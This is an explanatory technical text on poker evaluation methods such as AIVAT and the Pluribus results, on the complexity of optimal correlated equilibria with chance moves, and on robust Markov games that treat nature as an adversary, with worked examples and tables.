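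AIVAT does not correct for chance in human decisions because a human, unlike a program, cannot report the probability of each move. The correction requires those probabilities, so AIVAT could not correct for cards with unknown odds either.

AIVAT also averages over the private cards that the program might have held. The opponent cannot see these cards and would have acted in the same way, so the opponent's factor in the reach probabilities cancels out. The averaged payoff is

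$$\frac{\sum_{z'}\pi_a(z')\,u(z')}{\sum_{z'}\pi_a(z')}$$

The sum covers every ending $z'$ that is equally consistent with the opponent's actions and information, and $\pi_a$ is the product of Nature's and the program's probabilities.

Take Kuhn poker, with a human as Player 1 and a program as Player 2 using its optimal policy. The human has a Queen, checks, and calls the program's bet. The program has a Jack with weight 1/6 × 1/3 = 1/18 and loses 2, or has a King with weight 1/6 and wins 2. The average is

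$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{18}(-2)+\tfrac16(2)}{\tfrac1{18}+\tfrac16}=1$$

This part of the program's score is therefore 1 whichever card it had. AIVAT also averages over the possible private cards when it corrects for luck.

Burch and colleagues tested the method on a million hands of two-player no-limit hold'em, in which a program played against itself:

| Method | Standard deviation per hand, in chips |
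|---|---|
| **Raw winnings** | 26.0 |
| **MIVAT** | 21.3 |
| **MIVAT, averaged over private cards** | 16.1 |
| **AIVAT, with one policy known** | 8.1 |

The number of hands needed for a given precision is proportional to the square of the standard deviation. AIVAT cuts the standard deviation to less than a third, so it needs about a tenth as many hands.

Poor value estimates reduce the benefit. In Leduc poker, Burch and colleagues used estimates from equilibrium play to score a match between an equilibrium player and an opponent that called or raised at random. The standard deviation fell from 5.8 to 1.4 chips when just the equilibrium player's policy was known, but only to 1.8 when both policies were known, because the estimates did not suit the random player.

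AIVAT can also reduce the number of hands needed by more than a factor of ten. Schmid reports on a match in which the program DeepStack played 44,852 no-limit hands against 33 players. Its raw win rate was 492 ± 220 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and its AIVAT score was 486 ± 40. Without AIVAT, an interval that narrow would take about thirty times as many hands. *PokerSkill* (2026), a test of language models at poker, reports that a commercial version of AIVAT made 5,000 hands as informative as about 150,000 without it.

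### Pluribus against the professionals

DeepStack won by so much that its raw winnings alone showed it was the better player. The raw winnings of Pluribus, a program that Brown and Sandholm (2019) built for six-player no-limit hold'em, suggested instead that it was weaker than its opponents. In the main experiment in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13 who had each won at least $1 million at poker.

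The usual unit for such results is the milli-big-blind (mbb), a thousandth of a big blind. The big blind in this experiment was $100, so 1 mbb was 10 cents.

| | Pluribus's win rate (mbb per hand) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| **Raw winnings** | −70 | 88 |
| **AIVAT** | +48 | 25 |

Pluribus finished about $70,000 behind in play money, but its adjusted result was a gain of nearly $5 a hand. The two figures are compatible because, with a standard error of 88, a player with a true win rate of +48 would finish at −70 or worse about one time in eleven. The experiment would have needed about (88/25)² ≈ 12 times as many hands to reach a standard error of 25 from raw winnings alone.

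The evidence that Pluribus was better than its opponents is good but not overwhelming. Brown and Sandholm report a one-sided p-value of 0.028, meaning that if Pluribus had only been breaking even, it would have scored at least this well 2.8% of the time. A two-sided test, which also considers whether Pluribus was losing, would give about 0.056, just over the usual limit of 0.05. Brown and Sandholm left out 13 hands played beyond the planned 10,000, although these would have raised the win rate from 47.7 to 50.9, a large change for so few hands.

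A second experiment supports the result. Two professionals each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus, and the program won 32 mbb per hand with a standard error of 15.

AIVAT could not be used to rank the professionals because their policies were unknown and Pluribus played little part in most of their hands. Little luck could be removed apart from the luck of the cards. Brown and Sandholm instead subtracted the expected value of each deal, given everyone's private cards, from the players' results. The standard errors for individual players still ranged from 86 to 515 mbb.

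This uncertainty affected the professionals' pay, which depended on their luck-adjusted results. They earned $1 per hand plus half a cent for every mbb, within limits of $0.40 and $1.60. An error of 86 mbb could therefore change a player's pay by 43 cents a hand.

### Estimates fitted to the results

The proof holds for any value estimates, provided that the analyst chooses them without knowing which cards were dealt. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction*, used the published Pluribus hands to show what happens when this condition is not met. They did not have Pluribus's policy, so they corrected only for the cards, as MIVAT does.

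Researchers let the estimated value of every relevant position be any number. A computer then chose these numbers to make the adjusted results vary as little as possible from hand to hand. Afterwards, all 14 players appeared to win between 2,006 and 2,064 mbb per hand, most with small standard errors. Poker players consider even 100 an immense win rate. The players also cannot all have won, because whatever one player wins, the others must lose.

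The two-card game shows how this can happen. Suppose an analyst sees that the player drew the good card and won 12, and only then assigns a value of 0 to the good card and 4,000 to the bad one. The average value is 2,000, so the player appears to have had bad luck worth 2,000, and the adjusted result is 2,012. If the analyst had chosen these values before the deal, the player would have been equally likely to draw the bad card and get an adjusted result of −2,006, and the two results would have averaged 3 as usual. By choosing the values after seeing the good card, the analyst avoids the risk of getting −2,006.

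In a second test, Kim and Sandholm adjusted the estimates to make a chosen player's t-statistic, the average divided by its standard error, as high or as low as possible. Values above about 2 or below about −2 normally count as significant. Pluribus's t-statistic reached +93 with one set of estimates and −95 with another, from the same 10,000 hands. They could also make each of the other players appear to be a highly significant winner or loser.

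Kim and Sandholm's remedy is to finalize the value estimates before looking at the evaluation hands. An analyst can still learn the estimates from data, as White and Bowling did, but the data must come from other hands. Kim and Sandholm know of no published evaluation that broke this rule, and they accept the original Pluribus result as correct.

Even with the estimates fixed, an experimenter could bias the result by checking the score after each hand and stopping as soon as it looked favourable. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) combines AIVAT with stopping rules designed to remain valid under constant checking, and applies this method to 71,439 recorded hands from 15 poker agents based on language models.

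### Giving uncertain hands less weight

Kim and Sandholm also propose a way to save hands. A learned value estimate may be reliable for common positions and little better than a guess for rare ones. They used a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each estimate, and calculated how uncertain the adjusted result $\hat u_t$ of each hand *t* was as a consequence. They then took a weighted average:

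$$\bar u=\frac{\sum_t w_t\,\hat u_t}{\sum_t w_t},\qquad w_t=\frac{1}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat u_t)}$$

They divided the Pluribus hands into ten parts and scored each part with estimates learned from the other nine. These are the results for Pluribus, in mbb per hand:

| Method | Win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| **Raw winnings** | −70 | 88 |
| **White and Bowling's MIVAT** | −98 | 85 |
| **Kim and Sandholm's MIVAT, equal weights** | −25 | 99 |
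| **Kim and Sandholm's MIVAT, weighted** | −22 | 75 |
| **AIVAT, with Pluribus's policy known** | +48 | 25 |

Weighting lowered the method's standard error from 99 to 75, so it needs 43.0% fewer hands than the unweighted version for the same precision. But the unweighted version was less precise than raw winnings, and compared with those, the weighted version needs about 27% fewer hands. AIVAT remains far more precise because it uses Pluribus's policy.

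The weighted average can also be biased. Suppose half of a player's hands have small pots, with an average result of +1, and half have large pots, with an average result of −3. The player loses an average of 1 per hand. If the results from large pots have four times the variance, they get a quarter of the weight of those from small pots, and the weighted average is (1 − 0.75)/1.25 = +0.2, which wrongly indicates that the player is winning.

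In a large sample, the bias is the covariance between weights and results, divided by the average weight. Kim and Sandholm estimate it at only 3 mbb for the weighted result in the table. They argue that their model should in theory produce no bias, because its uncertainty does not depend on the payoffs it learns from. They make the same argument for two other models, but weighting with those models moved Pluribus's win rate from −80 to 0, with an estimated bias of 80, and reduced the standard error only from 83 to 74. An analyst should therefore check the bias in each case before relying on the weights.

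### How much of one result was luck

An unweighted correction with estimates fixed in advance gives the right win rate in the long run, but the luck it assigns to a single hand depends on the estimates. In the two-card game, drawing the good card counts as luck of 10, 4 or 9 in different rows of the table, though each of these rows has the correct average of 3.

Exact expected payoffs would be a natural standard, and they give 9. But in real poker they depend on how everyone would have played the rest of the hand, which nobody knows when some players are human.

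Exact estimates would not show how well someone played a particular hand either. If the analyst also knew every player's policy, AIVAT would give every hand the same score, the long-run average. A brilliant bluff and a foolish one by the same program would score the same, because the choice between them would count as luck. *AV-AIVAT* uses the fact that all hands should score the same in this case to check that its software works.

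Testers now publish figures for luck as well as for skill. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) reports two estimates per 100 hands, a "Chance Correction" for the cards and an "Action Correction" for the opposing program's random choices. The Pluribus data suggest that such estimates can differ widely even over 10,000 hands. By White and Bowling's method, the cards raised Pluribus's result by 28 mbb per hand, but by Kim and Sandholm's unweighted method, they lowered it by 45. The AIVAT score implies that bad luck, including luck in Pluribus's own random choices, lowered the result by 118.

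## Correlated equilibrium: chance moves can make a game harder to solve

Knowing Nature's probabilities made the Pluribus results easier to interpret, but a game can be very hard to solve even when everyone knows the odds of every chance move. This happens, for example, when a mediator tries to coordinate players who have seen different chance moves.

A mediator is an outsider who recommends moves but cannot enforce them. The mediator draws a combination of moves from a distribution that all the players know, and tells each player only their own move. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey. Aumann introduced the idea in 1974.

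Take the earlier example of Ann and Bob, who can each yield or stand firm, and add these payoffs (Ann's first):

| | Bob yields | Bob stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Ann stands firm** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Without a mediator, the best Nash equilibrium has a total payoff of about 9.3, with each player yielding two times in three. Suppose a mediator instead draws recommendations from the common prior in that example, which gives probability 1/3 to every outcome except both standing firm. If Ann hears "yield", she expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from disobeying. If she hears "stand firm", she gets 7 from obeying and 6 from disobeying. The same is true for Bob, so both obey, and the expected total rises to 10.

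The mediator can raise the total further, to 10.5, by having both players yield half the time and each stand firm alone a quarter of the time. If both were told to yield more often than that, at least one player would gain by disobeying an instruction to yield. A computer can find this optimum by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a weighted sum under linear constraints. Here the unknowns are the probabilities of the four cells.

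### Recommendations that arrive during play

The timing of recommendations matters in a game tree. In *Extensive-form correlated equilibrium* (von Stengel and Forges, 2008), the mediator draws a move for every information set before play begins, but reveals each one only when a player reaches that information set. A player who disobeys gets no further recommendations. If no player can gain by disobeying at any point, the mediator's distribution is an extensive-form correlated equilibrium.

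Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, go through one of von Stengel and Forges's examples. Nature makes a job applicant strong or weak with equal probability, and only the applicant knows which. The applicant sends an eager letter or a generic one. The company sees the letter and accepts or rejects. The applicant's payoff comes first:

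| | Company accepts | Company rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong applicant** | 4, 10 | 0, 6 |
| **Weak applicant** | 6, 0 | 0, 6 |

The mediator tosses a coin to choose which kind of letter is the password. It tells a strong applicant to send the password and a weak one to send a letter chosen by a second coin toss. It then tells the company "accept" if the letter the company receives is the password and "reject" otherwise.

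A weak applicant does not know the password, so either letter works half the time. When the company hears "accept", the applicant is strong with probability 2/3, and accepting is worth 20/3, slightly more than the 6 from rejecting, so everyone obeys. The applicant's expected payoff is 3.5 and the company's is 6.5, for a total of 10.

The scheme would fail if the mediator gave each player a complete set of recommendations at the start. A weak applicant would then know which letter a strong applicant would send, and would send the same one. Game theorists call an equilibrium with recommendations given this way a normal-form correlated equilibrium. In every such equilibrium of this game, the company rejects everyone and the total is only 6.

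### Why private signals make the best equilibrium hard to find

The direct way to find the best equilibrium is to list every complete plan, as in the table for Ann and Bob. But a player with 20 information sets and two moves at each has more than a million plans. Von Stengel and Forges instead use the probabilities of pairs of moves, one from each player, that belong to information sets on the same path through the tree. These probabilities have to be consistent with each other. For example, if $v(a,b)$ is the probability that the mediator recommends $a$ at one of Ann's information sets and $b$ at one of Bob's, then

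$$\sum_a v(a,b)=v(b)$$

The right-hand side, the probability of $b$, has to be the same whichever of Ann's information sets the sum covers.

Von Stengel and Forges prove that for two players with perfect recall and no chance moves, such constraints and the conditions for obedience together describe all the extensive-form correlated equilibria. The number of constraints is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the tree, so linear programming can find the equilibrium with the highest total payoff in polynomial time. With chance moves or a third player, finding that equilibrium is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

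A small card game shows what goes wrong. Nature deals Ann and Bob one card each, and each card is independently red or black with equal probability. Each player sees only their own card and then raises their left or right hand, without seeing what the other does. They win $1 each if their hands follow this table:

| | Bob has red | Bob has black |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann has red** | same hand | same hand |
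| **Ann has black** | same hand | different hands |

For each deal, the mediator could toss a coin to choose between the two winning combinations. Each player would then raise each hand with probability 1/2, whatever the cards, so all the sums agree. The linear constraints therefore allow a solution in which Ann and Bob always win.

Every plan loses at least one of the four deals. A complete plan recommends one hand for each of Ann's cards and one for each of Bob's. If it wins the three deals that require the same hand, all four recommendations are the same, so it loses when both cards are black. Mixing plans does no better, so each player can expect at most $0.75.

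With more signals, the mediator has to solve a logic puzzle. For example, suppose Nature picks at random one of three statements from a formula that Cheval and colleagues use: "*x* is true", "*x* is false or *y* is true", and "*x* is false or *y* is false". Ann sees the statement and chooses one of its parts. Bob hears only whether that part is about *x* or *y*, and answers "true" or "false". Both win $1 if Bob's answer makes Ann's part correct.

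Since Bob doesn't know which statement Ann saw, a complete plan fixes one answer for *x* and one for *y*. No pair of answers satisfies all three statements, so the best plan wins two times in three. If a list of statements is consistent, the mediator can make Ann and Bob win every time. A method that always found the best equilibrium would therefore show whether any such list is consistent, which is a well-known NP-hard problem.

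Suppose a third player, Carol, replaces Nature. She picks the statement and wins $1 whenever Ann and Bob lose. If the statements are consistent, the best equilibrium has a total payoff of $2. If they are not, every plan fails for some statement, so Carol could sometimes win by ignoring the mediator and picking at random, and no equilibrium can have a total of $2. Finding the best equilibrium is again NP-hard. Nature has no stake in the outcome, but its private moves can make this problem as hard as adding a player who benefits when Ann and Bob lose.

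### What remains easy

The result concerns the best equilibrium. Huang and von Stengel showed in 2008 that a computer can find one extensive-form correlated equilibrium in polynomial time, even with chance moves and many players. Their algorithm is mainly of theoretical interest because, according to *Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* (2019), it does not scale beyond extremely small games. *Optimal Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2022) describes more practical learning methods, in which each player adjusts their own policy to reduce regret. After *T* rounds, the record of play is an approximate equilibrium with an error of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. But the players cannot control which equilibrium they approach, and it may have a low total payoff.

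Two-player zero-sum games also remain easy to solve, even with private chance moves. If both players have perfect recall, linear programming finds a Nash equilibrium in polynomial time. No correlated equilibrium gives either player a higher expected payoff, because the payoffs sum to zero and each player can secure the value of the game by ignoring the mediator. In Kuhn poker, for example, every extensive-form correlated equilibrium gives Player 1 an expected payoff of −1/18.

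### When both players see every chance move

The card game no longer has this problem if both cards are dealt face up. Ann and Bob then have a separate information set for each of the four deals, so the mediator can give different advice for each deal, and they always win.

In *Polynomial-Time Computation of Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games*, Farina and Sandholm (2020) prove that a computer can find the best extensive-form correlated equilibrium in polynomial time for any two-player game in which both players have perfect recall and see every chance move.

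Their proof uses a broader condition. Two information sets are connected if a single path through the tree can pass through both. A game is triangle-free if it does not contain four different information sets with these properties:

- $I_1$ and $I_2$ belong to Player 1, who has made the same earlier moves before both.
- $J_1$ and $J_2$ belong to Player 2, who has made the same earlier moves before both.
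- $I_1$ is connected to $J_1$ and $J_2$, and $I_2$ is connected to $J_2$.

The card game with hidden cards has such a group. $I_1$ and $I_2$ are Ann's information sets with a red and a black card, and $J_1$ and $J_2$ are Bob's.

Public chance moves rule this out. Suppose a game with only public chance moves did contain such a group:

1. Take one path through $I_1$ and $J_1$, and another through $I_2$ and $J_2$. The paths must separate before they reach any of these sets. Otherwise, two sets of the same player would lie on one path, and that player would have made an extra move before the later one.
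2. Player 1 cannot have caused the separation, because Player 1 made the same moves before $I_1$ and $I_2$. For the same reason, Player 2 cannot have caused it either. It must be a chance move.
3. Both players saw the result. At $I_1$, Player 1 knows that chance took the first branch, and at $J_2$, Player 2 knows that it took the second.
4. No path can follow both branches, so $I_1$ and $J_2$ are not connected. This contradicts the third property.

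Without chance moves, the argument already ends at step 2, so every two-player game without chance is triangle-free.

Some games with private chance moves also qualify. Farina and Sandholm compare three small games in which Player 1 sees a coin toss and then moves left or right, after which Player 2 moves:

| What Player 2 sees | Is the toss public? | Is the game triangle-free? |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | no | yes |
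| **The toss, but not Player 1's move** | yes | yes |
| **Player 1's move, but not the toss** | no | no |

In the first game, Player 2 has only one information set, so it lacks the second one needed to complete the group. The job application has the structure of the third game, because the company sees the letter but not the applicant's type. That doesn't make such a small game difficult in practice, because NP-hardness concerns how the work grows as games get larger, and the triangle-free condition is sufficient but not necessary for a fast solution.

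In a triangle-free game, the linear constraints on pairs of moves allow only what a mediator can do. Farina and Sandholm show that the constraints have this property exactly when every corner of the region they define consists of zeros and ones, and so represents a definite plan. The impossible solution to the card game is a corner with probabilities of 1/2.

A polynomial-time method can still be slow. Farina and Sandholm tested their method on Goofspiel, a game in which players bid hidden cards for prizes that are revealed publicly. With five cards in each deck, the game had 36 million relevant pairs of move sequences. A commercial linear programming solver used about 200 gigabytes of memory, needed 90 minutes to prepare and then took more than 20 minutes per step. A regret-based method took about six seconds per step and reached a fairly accurate solution within 12 minutes.

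### How much private information a game has

Most card games have both public and private chance moves. Zhang and colleagues measure the private chance by counting the different things each player might privately know at a given public point in the game, then adding the counts for all players. The size of their linear program grows roughly as $(bd)^k$, where *k* is the largest such total, *b* is the most moves a player has at a time, and *d* is the depth of the game tree.

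In Kuhn poker, each player can hold any of three cards, so *k* is 6. In two-player Texas hold'em, each player has 1,326 possible pairs of private cards, so *k* is 2,652 before any shared card appears. The method is therefore useful for games with many chance moves but little private information.

A mediator with a better memory can also make the problem easier. In *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2022) let players send messages to the mediator, who remembers them and can use one player's message to advise another. They prove that a computer can find the best equilibrium of this kind in polynomial time, even with private chance moves. In the card game, Ann and Bob would report their cards truthfully, since neither has any reason to lie. The mediator would then choose a winning pair of hands, and each player would get $1 instead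 of $0.75.

Zhang and Sandholm conclude that the hardness comes from the mediator's imperfect recall. In an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, the mediator advises Ann based on her card but has to advise Bob as if it had forgotten that card. Having the mediator collect reports changes the problem, because players with opposed interests may lie and may not want an outsider to know their private information.

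### Results from 2025

Cheval and colleagues prove that the original problem, deciding whether some extensive-form correlated equilibrium reaches a given total payoff, is NP-complete. This means it is NP-hard, but a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The solution can be short because every such equilibrium has an equivalent one that mixes only a polynomial number of complete plans.

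When players get all their recommendations at the start, the same question is PSPACE-hard if the game has chance moves and any number of players. PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and most computer scientists believe that some of these are much harder than any problem in NP. Cheval and colleagues prove the result by constructing games in which Nature picks one of many small tests at random. The players don't know which tests the others face, so the mediator's plan has to pass all of them. In some of these games, the best equilibrium has to mix exponentially many plans.

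An earlier version of the paper extended this result to games without chance moves. Cheval and colleagues found a flaw in that part and withdrew the extension, so it is still unknown whether the problem is PSPACE-hard without Nature.

They also found a problem involving agent-form correlated equilibria that is NP-hard for two players even without chance. In this kind of equilibrium, a player may disobey at only one information set and must obey again afterwards, as if a separate agent moved at each set. In their proof, one player picks both the statement and one of its parts, taking the roles of both Carol and Ann.

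### Moving the chance moves into a transition function

Merging Nature into the transition function leaves the players' information unchanged, so the difficulty remains. In the card game, the transition function would draw both cards, and the observation functions would show each player one. Every complete plan would still lose at least one deal in four.

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) studies a model of this kind with no Nature player, in which all the agents share one reward. Finding the best joint policy is NEXP-complete even with two agents, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for it, whether or not P = NP.

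Their proof resembles the card game. The environment randomly picks two squares on a grid, and each agent sees the position of only one. Each agent then names a tile for its square, and the team loses 1 if the two tiles could not belong to the same correct tiling. The agents can avoid every loss only if the whole grid has a correct tiling.

Part of the extra difficulty comes from the compact model. For a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 squares, the environment picks the two positions with only 40 coin tosses, but a policy must specify a tile for each of more than a million squares. A game tree would have a separate branch for every sequence of tosses, so the policy would be small compared with the tree.

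A transition function makes a game much less difficult to solve than it otherwise might when everyone can see the state. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2024), in *Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation*, study finite games in which two players take turns and both know the current state and everything that has happened. Their algorithm finds an extensive-form correlated equilibrium that is optimal up to a tiny error, in time polynomial in the size of the state model, even when the corresponding tree is exponentially larger. Every transition in these games may involve chance, but both players always see the result.

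## Robust Markov games: Nature as an opponent

In the games so far, the players have mostly known the odds of every chance move, even when they could not see the result. In practice, people often know only a range for the odds. Suppose a risky action yields 10, or −20 if there is a disaster, and a safe action always yields 4. If the probability of disaster is *q*, the risky action has an expected payoff of 10(1 − *q*) − 20*q* = 10 − 30*q*. This is 7 at *q* = 0.1, and the risky action is better than the safe one as long as *q* is below 0.2.

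Now suppose the player knows only that *q* lies between 0 and 0.3. The player can judge each action by its worst case. The risky action is then worth 1 and the safe one 4, so the player should choose the safe one. This is the maximin rule of the statistician Abraham Wald. In *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, Sniedovich states it informally as "In the face of uncertainty, assume the worst!" The rule uses no probabilities for the different values of *q*, whereas Harsanyi's players share a common prior over the possible types.

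In a game tree, the rule adds an adversary above the ordinary chance move:

```
Player
├── safe ........................................ 4
└── risky ── Adversary picks q from 0 to 0.3
             └── Nature
                 ├── disaster (q) ............. −20
                 └── no disaster (1 − q) ....... 10
```

The adversary picks the odds of a disaster to keep the player's payoff low, but whether the disaster happens is still random.

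### Games against nature

Wald asked how a statistician should make a decision, such as whether to accept a hypothesis, without knowing the true distribution of the data. He treated that distribution as an opponent's move. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Statistical game* defines nature's payoff in the resulting game as the statistician's loss. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1949) extended the theory of two-player zero-sum games for this purpose and proved that, under weak conditions, some decision rule minimizes the worst-case loss.

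Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied which axioms lead to which rules for such games, and also discussed equilibria when several players face nature together. Puppe and Schlag (2006) later found that the axioms for Wald's rule lead to it only if the payoffs possible in different states overlap. For example, a shopkeeper deciding what to stock can ignore earthquakes and still satisfy the axioms if every choice pays less in an earthquake than any choice pays without one.

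The obvious objection to treating nature as an opponent is that the weather bears no one ill will. *A Note on Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* says the worst-case rule has the decision-maker believe that the environment is "out to get" them. That belief would be strange, and it would also be a substantial claim about how the environment behaves. In an ordinary game, as Luce and Raiffa put it in 1957, all the uncertainty comes from the other players' unknown decisions, and knowing what those players want helps to predict them. But the modeller invented nature's goal, so it is no evidence about what the weather will do.

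In his 1950 book, also called *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald agreed that we can hardly say that Nature wants to maximize the statistician's risk. But since the statistician does not know Nature's choice, he thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if Nature did.

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, also treats the idea of a malevolent Nature as a misconception. One of his examples shows how the rule can guard against ignorance when there is no enemy. Three numbered coins are either one dime and two pennies or one penny and two dimes. You must guess whether the odd one out is a penny or a dime, and a wrong guess costs 8. For a fee of 1, you may look at one coin first.

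If you guess without looking, the best you can guarantee is an expected loss of 4, by tossing a coin. Looking at coin 1 does not help, because it might be the odd one. But if you pick the coin to inspect at random, it belongs to the matching pair with probability 2/3, whatever the arrangement. Guessing that the odd coin is of the other kind then gives an expected loss of 1 + 8/3, or about 3.67. Randomising helps here because it gives you known odds in place of unknown ones. A lone decision-maker who already knows the odds never gains by randomising, because the average payoff over several choices cannot exceed the payoff of the best one.

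Savage defends the rule only in part. If someone with a tip from a broker urges you to choose differently, you can answer that your choice can lose no more than a certain amount. That is a good answer if the amount is small and the alternative could lose many times as much, but a poor one if you have relevant information that the rule doesn't use. Savage imagines an even-money bet that American cars will no longer have internal combustion engines by 1970. Under the rule, you would toss a coin to decide whether to take the bet, though almost anyone would have seen that betting against it was a sound investment.

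### Payoff or regret

The rule that Savage partly defends is not quite Wald's. Savage measures loss as the gap between what an action earns and what the best action would have earned in the same state. Others call this regret. The two versions disagree about the risky action:

| | Value at *q* = 0 | Value at *q* = 0.3 | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Risky** | 10 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
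| **Safe** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| **Risky two times in three** | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Wald's version recommends the safe action. Savage's recommends taking the risk two times in three.

Savage thought the payoff version "utterly untenable" for statistics, and gave the example of a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it has a payoff of −1. Using it has a payoff of 1 if it is sound and −10 if it is defective, because of injuries. Suppose a free test is right 99% of the time, and the owner uses the ladder only if it passes. If the ladder is defective, the expected payoff is 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10) = −1.09, which is slightly worse than the −1 from always replacing it. Under the payoff version, the owner therefore replaces the ladder whatever the test finds. Under the regret version, the owner follows the test, because the largest regret from doing so is only 0.09.

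The problem is that the adversary can make the ladder certain to be defective. If the owner knows that at most 30% of such ladders are defective, the worst case of following the test is 0.3 × (−1.09) + 0.7 × 0.98 ≈ 0.36, well above −1. So the payoff version can give sensible advice only if someone has set reasonable limits on what the adversary may choose.

### The robust Markov game

A Markov game is a stochastic game like Shapley's, usually with any number of agents, in which everyone sees the state. Zhang, Sun and colleagues applied the payoff version of Wald's rule to learning in such games in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2020). They started from a racing platform for small self-driving cars, where policies trained in a simulator often did badly on a real track. The model came from operations research, where Kardeş, Ordóñez and Hall had published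 it in 2011.

A robust Markov game has sets of possibilities where an ordinary Markov game has exact rewards and transition probabilities:

- $\mathcal{R}_i(s)$ contains the possible reward lists for agent *i* in state *s*. Each list has one number for every combination of actions.
- $\mathcal{P}(s)$ contains the possible transition probabilities from state *s*.

These are the uncertainty sets. If the other agents' policies are fixed, the worst-case value of state *s* to agent *i* satisfies

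$$V_i(s)=\max_{\pi_i}\ \min_{\substack{R_i\in\mathcal{R}_i(s)\\ P\in\mathcal{P}(s)}}\ \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big(R_i(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_i(s')\Big)$$

Here $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the agents' policies produce the joint action *a*, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The agent commits to a policy, and the adversary then picks the rewards and transition probabilities that are worst for that policy. The future values $V_i(s')$ are also worst-case values. If the choice between the risky and the safe action repeated forever, with $\gamma=0.9$, always taking the safe action would be worth 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40. Always taking the risky one would be worth 70 at *q* = 0.1 and 10 in the worst case.

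The equation can overstate the worst case because the adversary chooses separately in each state. Suppose a cyclist rides out and back along a straight road, and the wind blows from one direction all day. A leg takes 5 units of energy against the wind and 1 with it, so the ride takes 6 whichever way the wind blows. If the two legs are separate states, each with its own uncertainty set, the worst case is a headwind in both directions, which uses 10 units. The modeller can bring the worst case back to 6 by fixing the wind's direction at the start and storing it in the state.

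### Robust equilibria

A robust Markov perfect Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each agent maximizes its own worst-case value in every state, given the others' policies. Zhang and colleagues adopt an existing proof that one exists whenever there are finitely many states and actions and the uncertainty sets are closed and bounded. They also give an equivalent definition that includes the adversary's policies. The adversary never needs to randomize in this definition, because the average of several models cannot be worse for the agent than the worst of them.

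Making the odds uncertain can remove an equilibrium. Suppose Alice and Bob can go on an expedition or stay at home. Staying pays 4. If both go, each gets 10, or −20 if there is a storm, which has probability *q*. Anyone who sets out alone gets 0. Alice's payoff comes first:

| | Both go | Only Alice goes | Only Bob goes | Both stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Known odds, *q* = 0.1** | 7, 7 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 4, 4 |
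| **Worst case, *q* up to 0.3** | 1, 1 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 4, 4 |

If the agents know the odds, both going and both staying are equilibria, but if they plan for the worst case, only both staying is. Doubt in one agent is enough to rule out the equilibrium in which both go. If Alice is sure that *q* is 0.1 but Bob thinks it may be as high as 0.3, Bob stays at home, and Alice would get nothing by going alone.

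### A separate adversary for each agent

Zhang and colleagues describe the uncertainty as chosen by "an implicit player, the nature, who always plays against each agent". A single opponent could not play against every agent when the agents' interests conflict.

Suppose Alice sells umbrellas and earns 10 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. Bob sells ice cream and earns 10 if it stays dry and nothing if it rains. The probability of rain is between 0.2 and 0.6. Alice's worst case is a 0.2 probability of rain, which gives her an expected income of 2. Bob's worst case is 0.6, which gives him 4. Their worst-case incomes add up to 6, but together they earn 10 in any weather, so an adversary who chose the probability of rain could not reduce their total income.

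The equation avoids this conflict because it has a separate minimum for each agent. In effect, Alice and Bob each have their own adversary, so Zhang and colleagues define nature's policy as a set with one member for each agent. An ordinary game tree cannot represent both adversaries as a single Nature player, because the branch for rain would need probability 0.2 in Alice's calculation and 0.6 in Bob's.

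Alice's 0.2 is the worst-case probability of rain for what she sells, not her belief, even though the two sellers look like players with different priors. If she switched to selling ice cream, her worst case would become 0.6. If the sellers pool their income and split it evenly, each is certain of 5, which is more than either expects alone in the worst case. If the probability of rain were known to be 0.4, Bob would expect 6 on his own, so pooling would lower his expected income.

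Uncertain rewards cause no such conflict, because one adversary can lower Alice's rewards while another lowers Bob's. After setting out the general model, Zhang and colleagues consider only uncertain rewards, including in all their experiments.

The extra adversaries also make the games harder to solve. A single agent and its adversary play a two-player zero-sum game, but with two or more agents, the payoffs no longer sum to zero, even if the agents are direct rivals.

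### Learning against a learned adversary

Zhang and colleagues first adapt Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state. Their version must solve for an equilibrium at every step, which can take a lot of computation. Their proof that it converges relies on conditions they consider restrictive.

Their practical algorithm, Robust-MADDPG or R-MADDPG, builds on MADDPG, a standard method for training several neural networks together. Each agent has a network for its policy, a critic that predicts its future reward, and a nature network that plays the adversary by predicting a reward for each state and joint action. Training repeats these steps:

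1. The agents act, and the program stores the states, actions and rewards.
2. The program draws a random batch of this data. It trains each critic to predict the nature network's reward, not the observed one, plus the discounted value of what follows.
3. It adjusts each agent's policy towards actions that the critic values more highly.
4. It adjusts each nature network to predict lower rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the observed ones.

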